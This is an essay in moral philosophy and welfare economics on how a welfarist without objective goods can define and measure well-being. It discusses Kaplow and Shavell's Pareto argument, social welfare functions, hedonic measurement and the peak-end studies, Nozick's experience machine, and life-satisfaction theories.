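# Measuring well-being without objective goods: what can a welfarist decision procedure count as welfare?

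## What must a welfarist know about well-being before deciding anything?

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Utilitarians are welfarists who try to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being. Welfare economists also rank taxes, regulations and public projects by their effects on well-being, though they may combine the individual figures differently. Welfarism appeals to people who have to make decisions for many others because it seems to replace disputes about justice with the factual question of who gains, who loses, and by how much.

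A welfarist cannot tell who gains or loses from a decision without knowing what gaining and losing consist in. Some welfarists deny that anything is good for a person regardless of her attitude to it, and also that she has rights by nature. They must then work out what well-being is, and how to measure it, from people's feelings, judgements and preferences, which can conflict even within one person.

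Much of the definition rests on the words "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Well-being can be negative, as for someone in unending agony, and one can assess it at a moment or over a whole life.

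G. E. Moore rejected the notion of "good for" in 1903. He argued that if I call pleasure "good for me", I can only mean that the pleasure I get is good or that my getting it is good, so the words "for me" add nothing. If he was right, welfarists have no subject matter of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, namely that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement anyone might make.

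A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine what anyone should do, so a welfarist usually adds consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has a better outcome. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, a critical study of the welfarist programme in American law, Taggart (2016) insists on keeping welfarism and consequentialism separate, because a person can accept either without the other.

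A standard of rightness, which settles what makes a choice right, also differs from a decision procedure, which is a method someone follows to reach a choice. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick pointed out that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at. R. M. Hare later illustrated the point with two characters. His "archangel" has no human limitations, foresees every consequence and should calculate. His "prole" has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and does better by trusting moral intuitions. Hare thought that how much a real person should calculate depends on which of them she resembles at the time.

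A standard for judging policies can refer to facts about well-being that nobody can find out. If the right policy is the one that gives people the most pleasure over their lives, it is right whether or not anyone can add pleasures up. A decision procedure, however, has to use evidence that somebody has. Its designer can treat questionnaire answers as evidence of well-being without assuming that well-being consists in giving those answers. But nobody can tell whether a measure is good without some idea of what well-being is, so the designer faces both that philosophical question and the question of how to measure well-being.

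### Three families of theory

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version of hedonism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depends on its duration and intensity. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit me if I got no enjoyment from it.

Desire theorists, also called preference satisfaction theorists, hold that a person is well off to the extent that what she wants comes about. They disagree over which wants count: those she has now, those that concern her life as a whole, or those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the current dominance of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas economists thought choices could reveal preferences.

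Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The perfectionists among these theorists add that such things are good for us because they perfect human nature.

The common worry that a government with an objective list would force it on people is a weak reason for rejecting such lists. Critics often call the lists élitist, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still accept a strict ban on interfering in their lives. The lists' reliance on intuition is not enough reason to reject them either, because the case for hedonism or for a desire theory also rests on reflective judgement in the end.

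A better reason, at least for someone designing a procedure, is how often the judgement is needed. A hedonist relies on it to choose her theory and can then look at people's pleasures, while an objective-list theorist relies on it for each item and for every trade-off between items. T. M. Scanlon, who himself thinks that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations are part of a good life, doubts that any theory will ever provide a way to compare them.

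### Doing without natural rights

The classic attack on natural rights is Bentham's essay on the 1789 French Declaration of the Rights of Man, long known as *Anarchical Fallacies* and now as *Nonsense upon Stilts*, after its most famous phrase. In an extract reprinted in 2014 as *Natural Rights are “Nonsense Upon Stilts”*, Bentham examines the claim that every political association exists to preserve natural and imprescriptible rights. He says the words scarcely have a meaning. If "natural" means anything here, he argues, it means the opposite of "legal", so the claim must be that people had rights before there were governments. He holds that legal rights exist because of government.

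Schofield (2003), in *Jeremy Bentham's 'Nonsense upon Stilts'*, takes the core of Bentham's argument to be that nothing exists behind a natural right except the personal desires of whoever asserts it. Bentham also thought the language of natural rights was dangerous. He wrote in the *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights* that the Declaration's drafters, by justifying one insurrection, invited more.

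He had no objection to using the word "right" to express a moral claim, but he gave up rights that hold against the general good. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described such rights as trumps. If someone has a right to publish pornography, officials act wrongly in stopping her even when they correctly believe that doing so would make the community better off. Taggart argues that a consistent consequentialist cannot keep rights of this kind, and cannot even permit respecting them where that would have the worse outcome. Bentham would probably not have minded this conclusion. Alexander writes in *Bentham, Rights and Humanity* that he would have enthusiastically agreed that he does not respect rights.

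Bentham rejected rights and put pleasure and pain in their place. His successors in law and economics kept his rejection of rights but mostly dropped his hedonism. The boldest statement of their position is *Fairness Versus Welfare* (Kaplow and Shavell 2003), an essay defending the book of the same name. Kaplow and Shavell maintain that policies should depend only on how they affect individuals' well-being. They give no independent weight to corrective justice (wrongdoers should compensate their victims), retributive justice (punishment should fit the crime) or the sanctity of promises.

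Ordinary people need not think this way in daily life. Kaplow and Shavell accept that moral intuitions are appealing and useful, but deny that these should serve as separate principles for assessing policy. Taggart explains that they treat legal scholars at work as close enough to what Hare calls "archangels", or ideal moral reasoners, because scholars have the training, time and peer review to calculate properly.

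Kaplow and Shavell define well-being as broadly as they can. It covers material comfort, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and anything else a person values, including a taste for seeing criminals punished as they deserve. What belongs in it, and with what weight, depends on "what actually matters to individuals", not on what the analyst thinks ought to matter to them. They avoid writing an objective list by letting each person determine what counts as her own well-being.

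### The Pareto argument

The argument against giving fairness weight in its own right that drew the most attention starts from the weak Pareto principle: if everyone is better off under one policy than under another, the first is preferable. Few people want to deny this. Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, try to show that anyone who gives fairness any weight at all must sometimes deny it.

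Suppose that all drivers have the same income and preferences, and that each is as likely to injure someone in an accident as to be injured. Society can make injurers pay for any harm they cause (strict liability) or only for harm they cause carelessly (negligence). Because the drivers are in the same position before any accident, whichever rule is better for one is better for all. Now suppose an analyst finds the negligence rule fairer because she thinks only wrongdoers should have to pay.

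Suppose each person's well-being is 100 under negligence and 90 under strict liability, and the analyst gives the fairness of the negligence rule a weight of 5. Fairness and well-being both favour negligence. If the administrative costs of the negligence rule then rise until well-being under it falls to 88, everyone is better off by 2 under strict liability. But the analyst still chooses negligence, because her total for it is 88 + 5 = 93, against 90 for strict liability.

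Giving fairness a smaller weight doesn't solve her problem. If fairness counts for only 1, costs that lower well-being to 89.5 have the same effect, because the total, 90.5, is still more than 90.

A more general version needs no symmetry between people. If fairness matters independently, there must be two possible situations, A and B, where each person is as well off in A as in B but the analyst ranks A higher because it is fairer. Suppose everyone in B then gets slightly more of something that benefits them all. If her ranking responds smoothly to such additions, a small enough one will leave the improved B below A, although everyone is better off in B.

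An analyst could avoid conflict with the Pareto principle by giving up the assumption of smoothness and letting fairness decide only where the two do not conflict. Kaplow and Shavell answer that her method would then change abruptly over trivial sums. If one person were made a penny worse off instead of a penny better off, considerations of fairness that previously had no force would decide the outcome. This is awkward, but it is not a contradiction, and critics such as Howard Chang have argued that plausible fairness principles do change abruptly at just such points.

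Taggart accepts that the general proof is valid but denies that it independently supports welfare economics. He argues in part that the Pareto principle, as the proof uses it, ranks situations, while Kaplow and Shavell draw a conclusion about policies. Someone may believe that A is the better situation but that she may not bring it about, for example because she has made a promise. The proof commits her to a harmful choice only if she is already a consequentialist. This objection is weaker against the 1999 article, where the principle is about policies from the start, but there the link between outcomes and choices is part of the premise.

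Taggart also doubts that the proof supports welfarism. It shows that fairness and the Pareto principle conflict, so it counts against fairness only for those who accept the principle. Taggart asks why anyone who thinks that something besides well-being can make a situation better would be sure that a situation in which everyone is better off is always better. In *The Grounds of Welfare*, a hostile review of Kaplow and Shavell's book, Coleman (2003) complains of "empty tautological claims". Kaplow and Shavell themselves grant that the conflict between fairness and welfare is a tautology in its general form, because they define fairness as whatever gives weight to something other than well-being.

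Taggart probably overstates this. Plenty of people think that fairness can justify making some individuals worse off but not making everyone worse off, and Kaplow and Shavell say that most defenders of fairness hold roughly this kind of mixed view. The argument is a real difficulty for them, because they have to give up the Pareto principle, give up independent weight for fairness, or accept the jumps. But this does not prove welfarism, and the 1999 article ends with the admission that reason alone does not show that it is wrong to choose rules that hurt everyone.

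Kaplow and Shavell's argument has no bearing on the nature of well-being, as they agree. They write that if someone prefers another account of well-being, the main arguments still hold with well-being "thus construed".

Taggart imagines a "welfare-taterist", who believes that each person's well-being depends only on the number of potatoes in the Grand Canyon. She would subsidise potato farming, build more roads to the canyon and fund research into potatoes that pack more tightly, because she thinks every delivery makes everyone better off. Taggart uses the example to show that there are many kinds of consequentialist calculation, but it also shows how little welfarism requires by itself. The welfare-taterist judges outcomes only by the well-being of individuals, and she favours no one. She can even use the Pareto argument, since on her view a planner who cares about anything apart from potatoes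 will sometimes make every person worse off. She reasons correctly from a false view of welfare, and welfarism itself does not rule that view out.

### The social welfare function

Economists write the welfarist position as a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one ranking of situations:

W(x) = F(u₁(x), u₂(x), ..., uₙ(x))

Here x is a complete description of a situation, u₁(x) is the well-being of the first person in that situation, and so on for all n people. F is the rule for combining these numbers. Everything else about x, such as who kept a promise or who deserved what, can affect W only by affecting someone's well-being. Usually, W must also rise when anyone's well-being rises and nobody's falls, and it must not depend on who has which level. A situation with Jill at 5 and Bill at 10 is then as good as one with Jill at 10 and Bill at 5.

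F need not be a simple sum. Taggart quotes an example from Shavell's *Welfare Economics, Morality, and the Law* (2004) of a rule that adds the square roots of people's utilities. In the example, two people have 200 units of utility between them.

| Utilities of the two people | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 50 and 150 | 200 | 7.07 + 12.25 = 19.32 |
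| 0 and 200 | 200 | 0 + 14.14 = 14.14 |

A utilitarian who adds the utilities is indifferent between the three situations. If we add the square roots of the utilities instead, the equal situation comes out best, because an extra unit adds more to W when it goes to the person who has less. Welfarists can therefore care about how well-being is distributed, as long as they do so through their choice of F.

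The choice of F is a value judgement, and Kaplow and Shavell say openly that welfarists have to make one. Taggart objects that an analyst who may appeal only to well-being could never give a reason for her choice of F. In his main example, an analyst multiplies the utilities of Native Americans by ten because of past injustice, which is a reason other than well-being. But an analyst who favours the square-root rule can say that a gain matters more to a person who is badly off, which is a claim only about well-being. So the objection seems to apply to some choices of F but not to others.

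Before an analyst can put numbers into F, she must know what they measure. Otherwise, she is no better placed than the planner with the potatoes.

She must also know what kind of scale the well-being numbers are on. Suppose they only rank each person's situations, so that 150 just means "better off than at 100". Then she may replace each number by its square, since everyone's ranking stays the same. But Shavell's rule takes square roots, which brings back the original numbers, so it now gives 200 in all three rows. The rule no longer favors equality, although nobody's life has changed. It therefore needs numbers that measure more than which of two situations is better for a person.

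Finally, she must know whether the same number represents the same level of well-being for different people. If both scales have the same zero but the second person's unit is a third the size of the first person's, then 50 for the first person and 150 for the second are equal levels of well-being, and the middle row describes equality.

Scale and comparability don't matter when a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because total well-being has gone up whatever the units. According to Coleman, economists brought Pareto rankings into utilitarian theory precisely to avoid comparing people. But these rankings don't settle most choices. In an example of Coleman's, everyone starts with nine units of some good except Jones, who has one. Later Jones has a hundred and everyone else has one. A Pareto ranking does not order the two situations, because Jones has gained and the others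 have lost. Kaplow and Shavell agree that one of two serious policy options will rarely if ever make literally everyone better off.

A welfarist must decide what welfare numbers measure even when a choice affects only one person. Suppose that Ana can take a promotion that would affect nobody else. She wants it and would choose it if left to herself. It would make her days less pleasant but raise her reported life satisfaction, the score she gives when asked how her life is going overall. If she knew what the job was like, she would decline it.

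| What Ana's number measures | Effect of the promotion |
|---|---|
| How pleasant her days are | Falls |
| Her own rating of her life | Rises |
| Whether she gets what she now prefers | Rises |
| Whether she gets what she would prefer if she knew what the job was like | Falls |

If everyone else's number stays fixed, W rises or falls with Ana's, whether F is a sum, a sum of square roots or any other rule that increases with each person's well-being. The Pareto principle does not help, because it also depends on her number. Kaplow and Shavell's inclusive definition does not determine that number either. Ana cares about her days, her view of her life and her ambition. Under the definition, an analyst must respect what matters to her, but it does not specify which of these to follow when they conflict.

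Kaplow and Shavell set such cases aside by assuming, for convenience, that people fully understand how each situation affects their well-being. They add in a footnote that when people misunderstand this, the argument applies to their actual well-being, not their mistaken preferences. Ana's preference for the promotion may well be mistaken, but to say so, an analyst needs an account of her actual well-being that does not come from that preference.

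## Can well-being be measured as pleasure and pain?

A hedonist thinks that the promotion is bad for Ana if it makes her life less pleasant overall, however much she wants it. This view has a strong argument behind it, though it can sound dismissive of her ambition. If a woman read the great novels, kept a wide circle of friends and won prizes, all without enjoying any of it, it is hard to say what good these things did her. A hedonist can explain why, because on this view novels, friends and prizes benefit people only through the enjoyment they bring. A desire theorist has more trouble with the case, because the woman may have wanted the prizes and got them.

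Hedonism would also provide a single quantity to add up. An official comparing a faster commute with a quieter street doesn't need separate theories of the value of time and silence if both matter only because they make people's experiences more pleasant.

The quantity does not depend on what people choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility, meaning the weight they have in his choices, but very different experienced utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are to use. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the shocks do him no harm.

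### Adding up moments

One could measure a pleasure by multiplying Bentham's two dimensions, intensity and duration. Two hours at intensity 3 would then equal one hour at intensity 6. But this only makes sense if intensity has a unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can detect. One pleasure is then three units more intense than another if three barely detectable steps separate them. Edgeworth had to assume that all these steps are equally valuable, which isn't obvious. A barely detectable worsening of a severe pain could matter more to someone than a barely detectable worsening of an itch.

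In 1881 Edgeworth also imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would trace the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface. The area between the curve and the zero line would be her happiness over the period. In modern notation, for an episode lasting from time 0 to time T:

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how pleasant experience is at time t, with negative values for unpleasant moments. Kahneman and colleagues call u(t) instant utility and U total utility. Researchers can approximate u(t) by asking people to report how they feel minute by minute, or by giving them beepers that prompt a report at intervals through the day.

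In simple cases, most of us would add up pleasure and pain anyway. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of a series of painful daily injections. If the difference between suffering nine injections and suffering seven is just the pain of two injections, then the overall suffering is a sum.

For the general case, Kahneman and colleagues start from three conditions:

- Attaching a stretch of neutral experience to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
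- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by the integral of v(u(t)), where v is some function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral moment. They need v because the reports may be only ordinal, ranking moments without showing how much better one is than another.

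Applying v can change which of two pains counts as worse. Ten minutes of pain rated 8 total 80 and thirty minutes rated 3 total 90, so the longer, milder pain is worse if we take the ratings at face value. If v squares the ratings, the totals are 640 and 270, and the shorter pain is worse. An analyst wouldn't need v if equal steps on the scale were equal steps in pleasantness, but she can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are.

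So someone has to judge how long a mild pain must last to be as bad as a short, severe one, and a hedonist can't get the answer directly from people's reports.

The zero point matters whenever episodes differ in length. Suppose a dull four-hour visit rates 1 throughout and a lively one-hour visit rates 3. Multiplying ratings by hours gives the dull visit the higher total, 4 to 3. But if the neutral point is half a point higher on the scale, the true ratings are 0.5 and 2.5, and the lively visit has the higher total, 2.5 to 2. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise the neutral point, and they compare it to temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ.

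The scale must also stay fixed over time, so that a 6 today is as pleasant as a 6 next year. This assumption seems reasonable within a single medical procedure. Kahneman and colleagues accept that it probably fails when comparing very different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to add up the pleasure and pain in a whole life.

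Finally, the integral ignores order. A life that starts badly and improves gets the same total as one that starts well and gets worse, if the moments are otherwise the same, though many people think the first life is better. A hedonist can reply that the moments would not be the same, because hope is pleasant and decline is depressing. But then u(t) has to capture every such effect. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) calls this requirement comprehensiveness and adds a second, personal independence, which requires an episode to be fully independent of any others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both requirements may be hard to find.

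### Cold water and colonoscopies

Even where the assumptions look safe, people's choices don't follow the integral. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested the simplest rule of adding up, that extra pain at the end of a painful episode makes it worse. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which still hurt, but less. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, then chose which trial to repeat.

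Of the 32 people, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, although choosing the short one would have minimised their pain. Among the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, five chose the long trial and six the short one. When the experimenters repeated the study without the running reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

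Most of the students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when choosing. One muttered afterwards that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down to keep his hand in the slowly warming water.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern among hospital patients in Toronto in 1996. They asked 154 people undergoing a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, to report their pain every 60 seconds and to rate the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, yet the correlation between duration and overall rating was only 0.03, as Kahneman and colleagues report. The average of the pain at its worst moment and at the end of the procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the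 overall rating. Psychologists call the first finding duration neglect and the second the peak-end rule. The doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure took.

The evidence for duration neglect seems stronger than the evidence for the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from earlier research and found that duration had essentially no effect on how people evaluated an experience afterwards. Peak and end predicted these evaluations well, with a correlation of 0.58, but so did the plain average of all the moments, to about the same degree. The cold-water experiment can't be used to distinguish the peak-end rule from averaging, because for most of the students the long trial had both a milder ending and lower average pain.

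The findings may also hold in ordinary life. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,889 people's momentary reports with their later judgements of the same periods. Peaks and endings again had a disproportionate influence on the later judgements, though this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

### Which figure should the welfarist use?

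Suppose a patient is in pain at level 8 for ten minutes. Her doctor could stop there or continue for five more minutes with the pain at level 3.

| | Total pain | Average pain | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes at 8 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Ten minutes at 8, then five at 3 | 95 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

The longer procedure contains 15 more units of pain, but the patient will probably remember it as better. A hedonist should use the total pain. If pain is what makes the procedure bad for the patient, five more minutes of it can't make the procedure better for her, and she isn't glad of those minutes at any point during them. The peak-end figure helps predict what she will say and do later, but it doesn't measure what she went through.

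But the hedonist also has to count what happens afterwards, including painful memories. If a kinder memory saves the patient 20 units of dread before her next appointment, the extra five minutes are worth the 15 units of pain they add. If she returns because of it for a test that catches a cancer early, they are worth far more. Both benefits belong in her total because both consist of later experiences.

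In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether such benefits exist by randomly assigning 682 patients to the normal procedure or to one where the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The final minutes hurt less in the modified procedure (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale), and those patients remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over a median of about five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though it became narrowly significant once the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reasons for the procedure and what the doctors had found. So the trial gives good evidence that the modified procedure improves patients' memories, but only weak evidence that it makes them more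 likely to return.

Most patients would probably refuse in advance to consent to extra pain just to have a nicer memory of the experience. Yet people who have lived through both a shorter and a longer version of an unpleasant experience tend to prefer the longer one, and we normally trust such first-hand knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues say it may not be easy to decide which of these preferences has authority. A strict hedonist would give authority to neither, because the pain counts the same whatever the patient prefers.

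"How painful was it in total?" is therefore a poor question for a questionnaire meant to measure the integral of pain over time, because the answers will hardly reflect duration. Kahneman and colleagues recommend collecting reports during the episode or, where this is too expensive, asking people separately how long it lasted and how it felt on average.

They say that their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility relevant, as it plainly is for a painful procedure, but they don't claim that well-being is total experienced utility. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, rejects the stronger claim that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures, and thinks economists would do better to keep using preference satisfaction. Anyone who holds that welfare consists only of pleasure has to account for much harder cases than colonoscopies.

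### The oyster and the higher pleasures

If only intensity and duration matter, a faint pleasure that lasts long enough is better than any human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and life as a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, or 8,000 in all, and the oyster's life contains a hundredth of a unit a year. The oyster's total passes the human's after 800,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

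Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. They can also use duration neglect to explain why this sounds absurd. If we judge a life by picturing a typical moment of it, the oyster's life will seem almost worthless at any length. I don't think this explanation is enough, because duration neglect mostly disappears when people compare two episodes directly. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who saw a longer and a shorter pain profile side by side almost always picked the one with less pain. People considering the oyster case are told the durations, and many still reject the oyster's life. But 800,000 years is much harder to imagine than an extra half-minute, so the hedonist's explanation has some force.

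John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, and that some are by their nature more valuable than others. In his view, the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. This also answers Thomas Carlyle, who had called the hedonism of the utilitarians a "philosophy of swine" for treating all pleasures as equally valuable.

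No single integral of intensity over time can reproduce Mill's ranking, because any steady positive intensity, however low, eventually produces a larger total than a finite human life does. A planner who followed Mill would need two totals, one for higher pleasures and one for lower, and would use the second only when options tied on the first. One more minute of Shakespeare for one reader would then outweigh any number of good dinners for everyone else.

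Mill would find out which pleasures are higher by consulting "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds. But the students in the cold-water experiment had experienced both trials within the hour, and most chose the one with more pain. People who have experienced both options can still compare them badly if they rely on distorted memories.

Critics have long complained that Mill had stopped being a hedonist. If reading Shakespeare is better because it is more pleasant, intensity and duration already account for that. If it is better because it is noble, as some of Mill's remarks suggest, then something other than pleasantness makes it good. A defender could reply that nobility makes the pleasure more pleasant and that only pleasantness has value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how nobility could do this, or why Mill did not just count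 nobility as good in itself. Counting it as good in itself would be an objective list theory, which a welfarist who rejects objective goods can't accept. She probably has to accept what hedonism implies about the oyster or give up hedonism.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's objection applies to any theory on which only experiences matter to well-being. In 1974 he asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, such as the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. They would be floating in a tank without knowing it, and the machine would never break down. A hedonist seems to have to recommend plugging in, since the machine could offer much more pleasure than ordinary life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, not just have the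 experience of doing so.

People might refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine for reasons that have nothing to do with their own well-being. Some can't believe that the machine is reliable, and others think they should stay in the real world to help people. They may also just prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Experimenters have tested this by telling people that they are already on a machine and asking whether they want to leave. People are much more willing to stay on it than Nozick's original case would suggest.

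The reversed question weakens Nozick's argument, but it isn't evidence for hedonism. If people prefer whatever life they already have, their answers to either version are weak evidence about the value of reality. Someone who chooses to stay in the machine may also care more about the friends and projects she believes she has there than about how pleasant her life is.

Another version of the case avoids the problem. Suppose one person lives a happy and accomplished life, and a machine records all her experiences. The machine then plays them to a second person, who has been on it since birth, and adds a small jolt of pleasure at the end. According to hedonism, the second life is better. Many people find this hard to believe, and neither distrust of machines nor attachment to their own lives explains why, since they are comparing the lives of two strangers.

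One hedonist reply explains the intuition away. People who consciously aim at pleasure tend to get less of it because they can't become absorbed in a book or a game. We therefore probably enjoy ourselves more if we believe that achievements and friendships are valuable apart from the pleasure they give. If this belief is useful whether or not it is true, our holding it is only weak evidence that it is true.

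I find this reply reasonable, but it seems to work against hedonism too. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an organism doing things like eating energy-rich food. An animal with such a signal would treat pleasure as worth having whether or not pleasure was good for it. If a hedonist distrusts our belief that achievement is good for us because that belief is useful, she needs to say why she trusts our belief that pleasure is good for us, which is at least as useful.

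I think the hedonist has a better reply, which is that wanting something is different from benefiting from it. People want many things that would not make their own lives go better, such as the success of a stranger they once met on a train. Perhaps they want a real novel or a real friendship in the same way. The experience machine shows that most of us care about more than our experiences, but concluding that these other things are good for us requires a further assumption. Desire theorists make that assumption, and whether a hedonist can reject it depends on what she thinks pleasure is.

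### What makes an experience a pleasure?

People enjoy eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo, but the three experiences don't seem to share one feeling. This makes it harder to measure well-being as a single quantity of pleasure.

On a felt-quality account, pleasures share a common feeling even though we can't easily pick it out. Defenders compare pleasures to colours, which look very different from one another but are all colours. Kahneman and colleagues also think that pleasures share an attribute people readily recognise. They point out that the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks vary with the strength of the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. This is good evidence about simple sensations like these, but weaker evidence about pleasures such as reading or watching Shakespeare.

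On an attitude account, an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude towards it. In the simplest version, a pleasure is an experience that the person wants to continue for its own sake. Eating a hamburger and playing water polo can then both be pleasures without having anything else in common. But some experiences that few people would call pleasurable also count as pleasures, such as diving in a deep, narrow cave, which a diver may want to continue.

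This definition, however, changes the explanation of why pleasure is good. A hedonist says that reading Shakespeare is good for someone because it is pleasant. But if "pleasant" means that she wants the experience to continue, then reading is good for her because she is getting something she wants, which is what a desire theorist would say. The two views then differ only in that the hedonist counts just those desires that concern a person's present experience.

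It is hard to justify counting only desires about experience. A would-be novelist on Nozick's experience machine wants her experience to continue, but she also wants to be writing a real novel. If the first desire makes the experience good for her, it isn't clear why the second should count for nothing. A hedonist with a felt-quality account can say that only the feeling matters, but one with an attitude account needs another reason to ignore the second desire. Perhaps the reason is that nothing can benefit a person unless it affects her experience, but Nozick's case challenges that claim.

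The felt-quality account has its own difficulty for a welfarist who rejects objective goods. If a certain feeling is good for people because of how it feels, it is good even for an ascetic who has the feeling and wants to be rid of it. Pleasure is then an objective good, even if it is the only one. To avoid this, the welfarist must say that the feeling benefits people only if they like it or want it, which makes welfare depend on attitudes again.

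She would also have to decide which attitudes to record. A student in the last half-minute of the long cold-water trial would presumably have said that he wanted it to stop. A few minutes later, he chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one. An attitude hedonist counts only what he wanted while his hand was in the water, but a desire theorist has to account for his later preference as well.

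## Can people's own ratings of their lives supply the measure?

A researcher can ask someone about her life as a whole instead of choosing among her passing attitudes. A standard survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The respondent applies her own standards, so nobody has to decide for her how much pleasant days matter compared with ambition. Ana would rate her life higher if she took the promotion, so by this measure taking it would be good for her.

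A life satisfaction question takes about half a minute to answer, while going through someone's previous day episode by episode takes about forty minutes. Even a hedonist might therefore use life satisfaction as quick evidence of pleasure. But the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that a high income does more for life satisfaction than for how people feel from moment to moment, so a hedonist who relied on these ratings would probably overvalue money.

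### Satisfaction as well-being itself

The philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks that well-being consists in authentic satisfaction with one's life. Satisfaction is authentic if it is informed, meaning it would survive learning the relevant facts, and autonomous, meaning it isn't the product of manipulation. If someone rates her life at 9 but would be miserable if she learned that her partner is unfaithful, Sumner doesn't count that rating.

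Sumner's view is attractive in cases where people knowingly give up happiness. A painter who is poor and often miserable might firmly believe that painting is the better life for her, even though she would be happier as an accountant. Sumner can agree with her, but a hedonist has to say she is wrong.

However, a survey records only her rating of 9, not whether she would still give it if she knew the truth about her partner. An analyst who followed Sumner strictly would therefore have to guess how people would rate their lives if they knew more.

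The philosopher Michael Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory of well-being is really a desire theory. He relies on Derek Parfit's distinction between local desires and global ones, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. A smoker may have a strong local desire for a cigarette but a global desire not to be a smoker. Plant asks how people could judge their lives as a whole except by comparing them with the lives they want. If there is no other way, being satisfied with one's life amounts to having one's global desires met.

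One objection is that getting what you want differs from thinking you have got it. Plant replies that desire theories and life satisfaction theories can each take either form. Some desire theorists count only what a person believes she is getting, and Sumner's information requirement rules out satisfaction that rests on false beliefs. This seems right about Sumner's theory, but the argument works less well for survey answers. A respondent may compare her life with her neighbours' lives, or with what she expected at twenty, and neither has to match what she wants. She may also call herself satisfied because her life is good enough, although she wants much more from it.

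Plant has two objections to the theory. He calls the first automaximisation. If a person's own judgement settles how well her life is going, she can make it go as well as possible by deciding that it does. Sumner's conditions don't prevent this, because she could be fully informed and free from manipulation and yet be satisfied with her life for a silly reason, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

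Most people probably can't become satisfied at will, any more than they can believe something at will. Plant thinks this doesn't matter, since a theory of well-being should hold in imaginary cases too. The objection also applies to real policy, because a government could raise ratings either by reducing poverty or by running courses that teach poor people to expect less. If the courses were open and voluntary, Sumner seems to have little reason to discount the higher ratings.

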